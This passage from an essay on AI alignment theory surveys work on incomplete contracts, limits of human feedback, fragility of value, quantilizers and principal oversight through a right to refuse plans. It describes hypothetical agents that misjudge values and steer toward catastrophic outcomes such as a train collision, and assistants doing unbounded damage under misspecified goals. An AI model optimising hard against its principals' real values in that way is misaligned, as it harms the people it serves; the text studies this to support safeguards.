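Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what the agent should do in every circumstance, but writing one is routinely impossible. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared writing a reward function for an AI system to writing such a contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right behaviour and reward for every pair of input and output.

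Since people can't write complete contracts, economists ask which incomplete ones work best. One solution is planned renegotiation, in which the parties leave some terms open and settle them when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI designers face the same choice between specifying more of the reward now and deferring the decision. Deferring can greatly reduce communication. Thirty yes-or-no circumstances can combine in about a billion ways, but a principal who meets one combination a day needs to give at most 365 instructions a year.

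Two papers from 2025 treat human feedback as the scarce resource. *The Alignment Bottleneck* models it as a two-stage channel in which people form judgments that reflect only part of their values, then express those judgments imperfectly. If the channel carries too little information to distinguish the possible sets of values, some risk of error remains however much data the designer collects. Suppose a system has to distinguish 1,024 sets of values, which takes ten bits, and the channel can carry only four. The paper's formula then puts the risk at at least half of a fixed loss that depends on how different the sets of values are.

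*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers a system that receives wrong feedback in a small share of situations. With a limited number of queries, the system cannot tell which of two possible worlds it is in, and any learning method loses value in one of them. If the feedback is unreliable in 1% of situations, only about one in a hundred queries about random situations will fall within that part. If the system can find out where the feedback is unreliable, it can direct its queries there and tell the two worlds apart.

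### The case for a fuller model of values

Uncorrected errors can matter more as an assistant's options multiply. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that steers the world towards the state it values most, and whose values match people's in all but a small fraction of possible states. If people regard no state as perfect, misjudging a single state can be enough for the agent to bring about the worst possible outcome.

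One example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings. The agent agrees with people about three of the settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With thirty switches there would be more than a billion settings, and a training process that guaranteed agreement on all but one in a billion could still produce an agent that preferred the collision.

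Cross and colleagues also show that an agent may care about everything people care about and still trade those things off badly. A restaurant agent could value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet give up all satisfaction to serve more meals. For worlds described by continuous quantities, they prove that the worst outcome can still occur unless agreement is perfect.

Each additional action available to an assistant doubles the number of plans that might be worth considering, and in the worst case, identifying the best plan takes a conversation at least as long as a full list of values or costs. An assistant that estimates the missing values and then searches hard for the highest-scoring plan is likely to find one whose value it has overestimated. This suggests that an assistant with more options needs a more complete model of its principal's values, because errors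 that are harmless among ten plans can determine which plan it chooses among a billion.

Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. In the continuous case, their construction adds a very thin spike at the worst state, and they do not consider this spike natural. The danger is also smaller if people would be completely happy with many states. If a quarter of all states are perfect, the agent would have to misjudge more than a quarter of all states to be certain of reaching the worst one.

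The danger also depends on how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues recommend studying quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the very best. If an agent misjudges one of the billion railway settings and picks at random from its top 1%, it will choose that setting about once in 10.7 million attempts.

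### The case for local preferences

The railway agent acts without asking anyone. An assistant could instead announce its plan and the cost, and let the principal refuse. This takes *m* bits for the plan, one number for the cost and one bit for the answer. If the principal judges the plan correctly, the result is never worse than doing nothing, whatever errors the assistant's model contains. In the 0/1 problem, this right of refusal guarantees a net value of at least 0, while guaranteeing that no gain of 1 is missed takes C(*m*, *m*/2) bits. The exponential bounds therefore concern missed opportunities more than harm, provided that people can foresee what a plan would do and have time to check it.

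*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an assistant that optimises an incomplete description of someone's values can do unlimited damage. In the same model, the assistant is certain to make the person better off if it limits its impact on the world or if the person stays involved, as long as designers implement these safeguards correctly.

A principal who stays involved can often answer by comparing the proposed plan with a few alternatives, as the owner did with AB. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when such comparisons are enough. In their model, an existing AI system produces several candidate responses to each prompt, and each candidate has at least some fixed chance of being acceptable. The learner sees examples in which someone has marked the acceptable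 candidates. It learns to compare two candidates at a time, then runs a tournament among the candidates for a new prompt. It doesn't have to estimate how good a response is or describe every response that would be acceptable.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that this kind of learning is possible exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which every way of labeling one response in each pair good and the other bad fits some principal the learner considers possible. If there are only 1,000 possible principals, the dimension is at most nine, because ten pairs can be labeled in 1,024 ways. But if a principal may assign 0 or 1 to every plan that uses twenty of forty actions, those plans form about 69 billion pairs, and every labeling of them fits some possible principal. The dimension is still finite, but comparisons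 alone do not make the problem manageable without some prior structure.

Local comparisons can also lead a principal to refuse the first step towards a valuable plan. Suppose actions A and B each cost 1, are worth nothing separately and are worth 10 together. If the assistant proposes one action at a time, a principal who judges each one alone will refuse both. An assistant that knows A and B are valuable together can propose the pair and needs only one more answer. In the hard 0/1 cases, refusals of smaller plans don't show which larger combination to try, so the assistant must either ask about an enormous number of combinations or already know something about what the principal wants.
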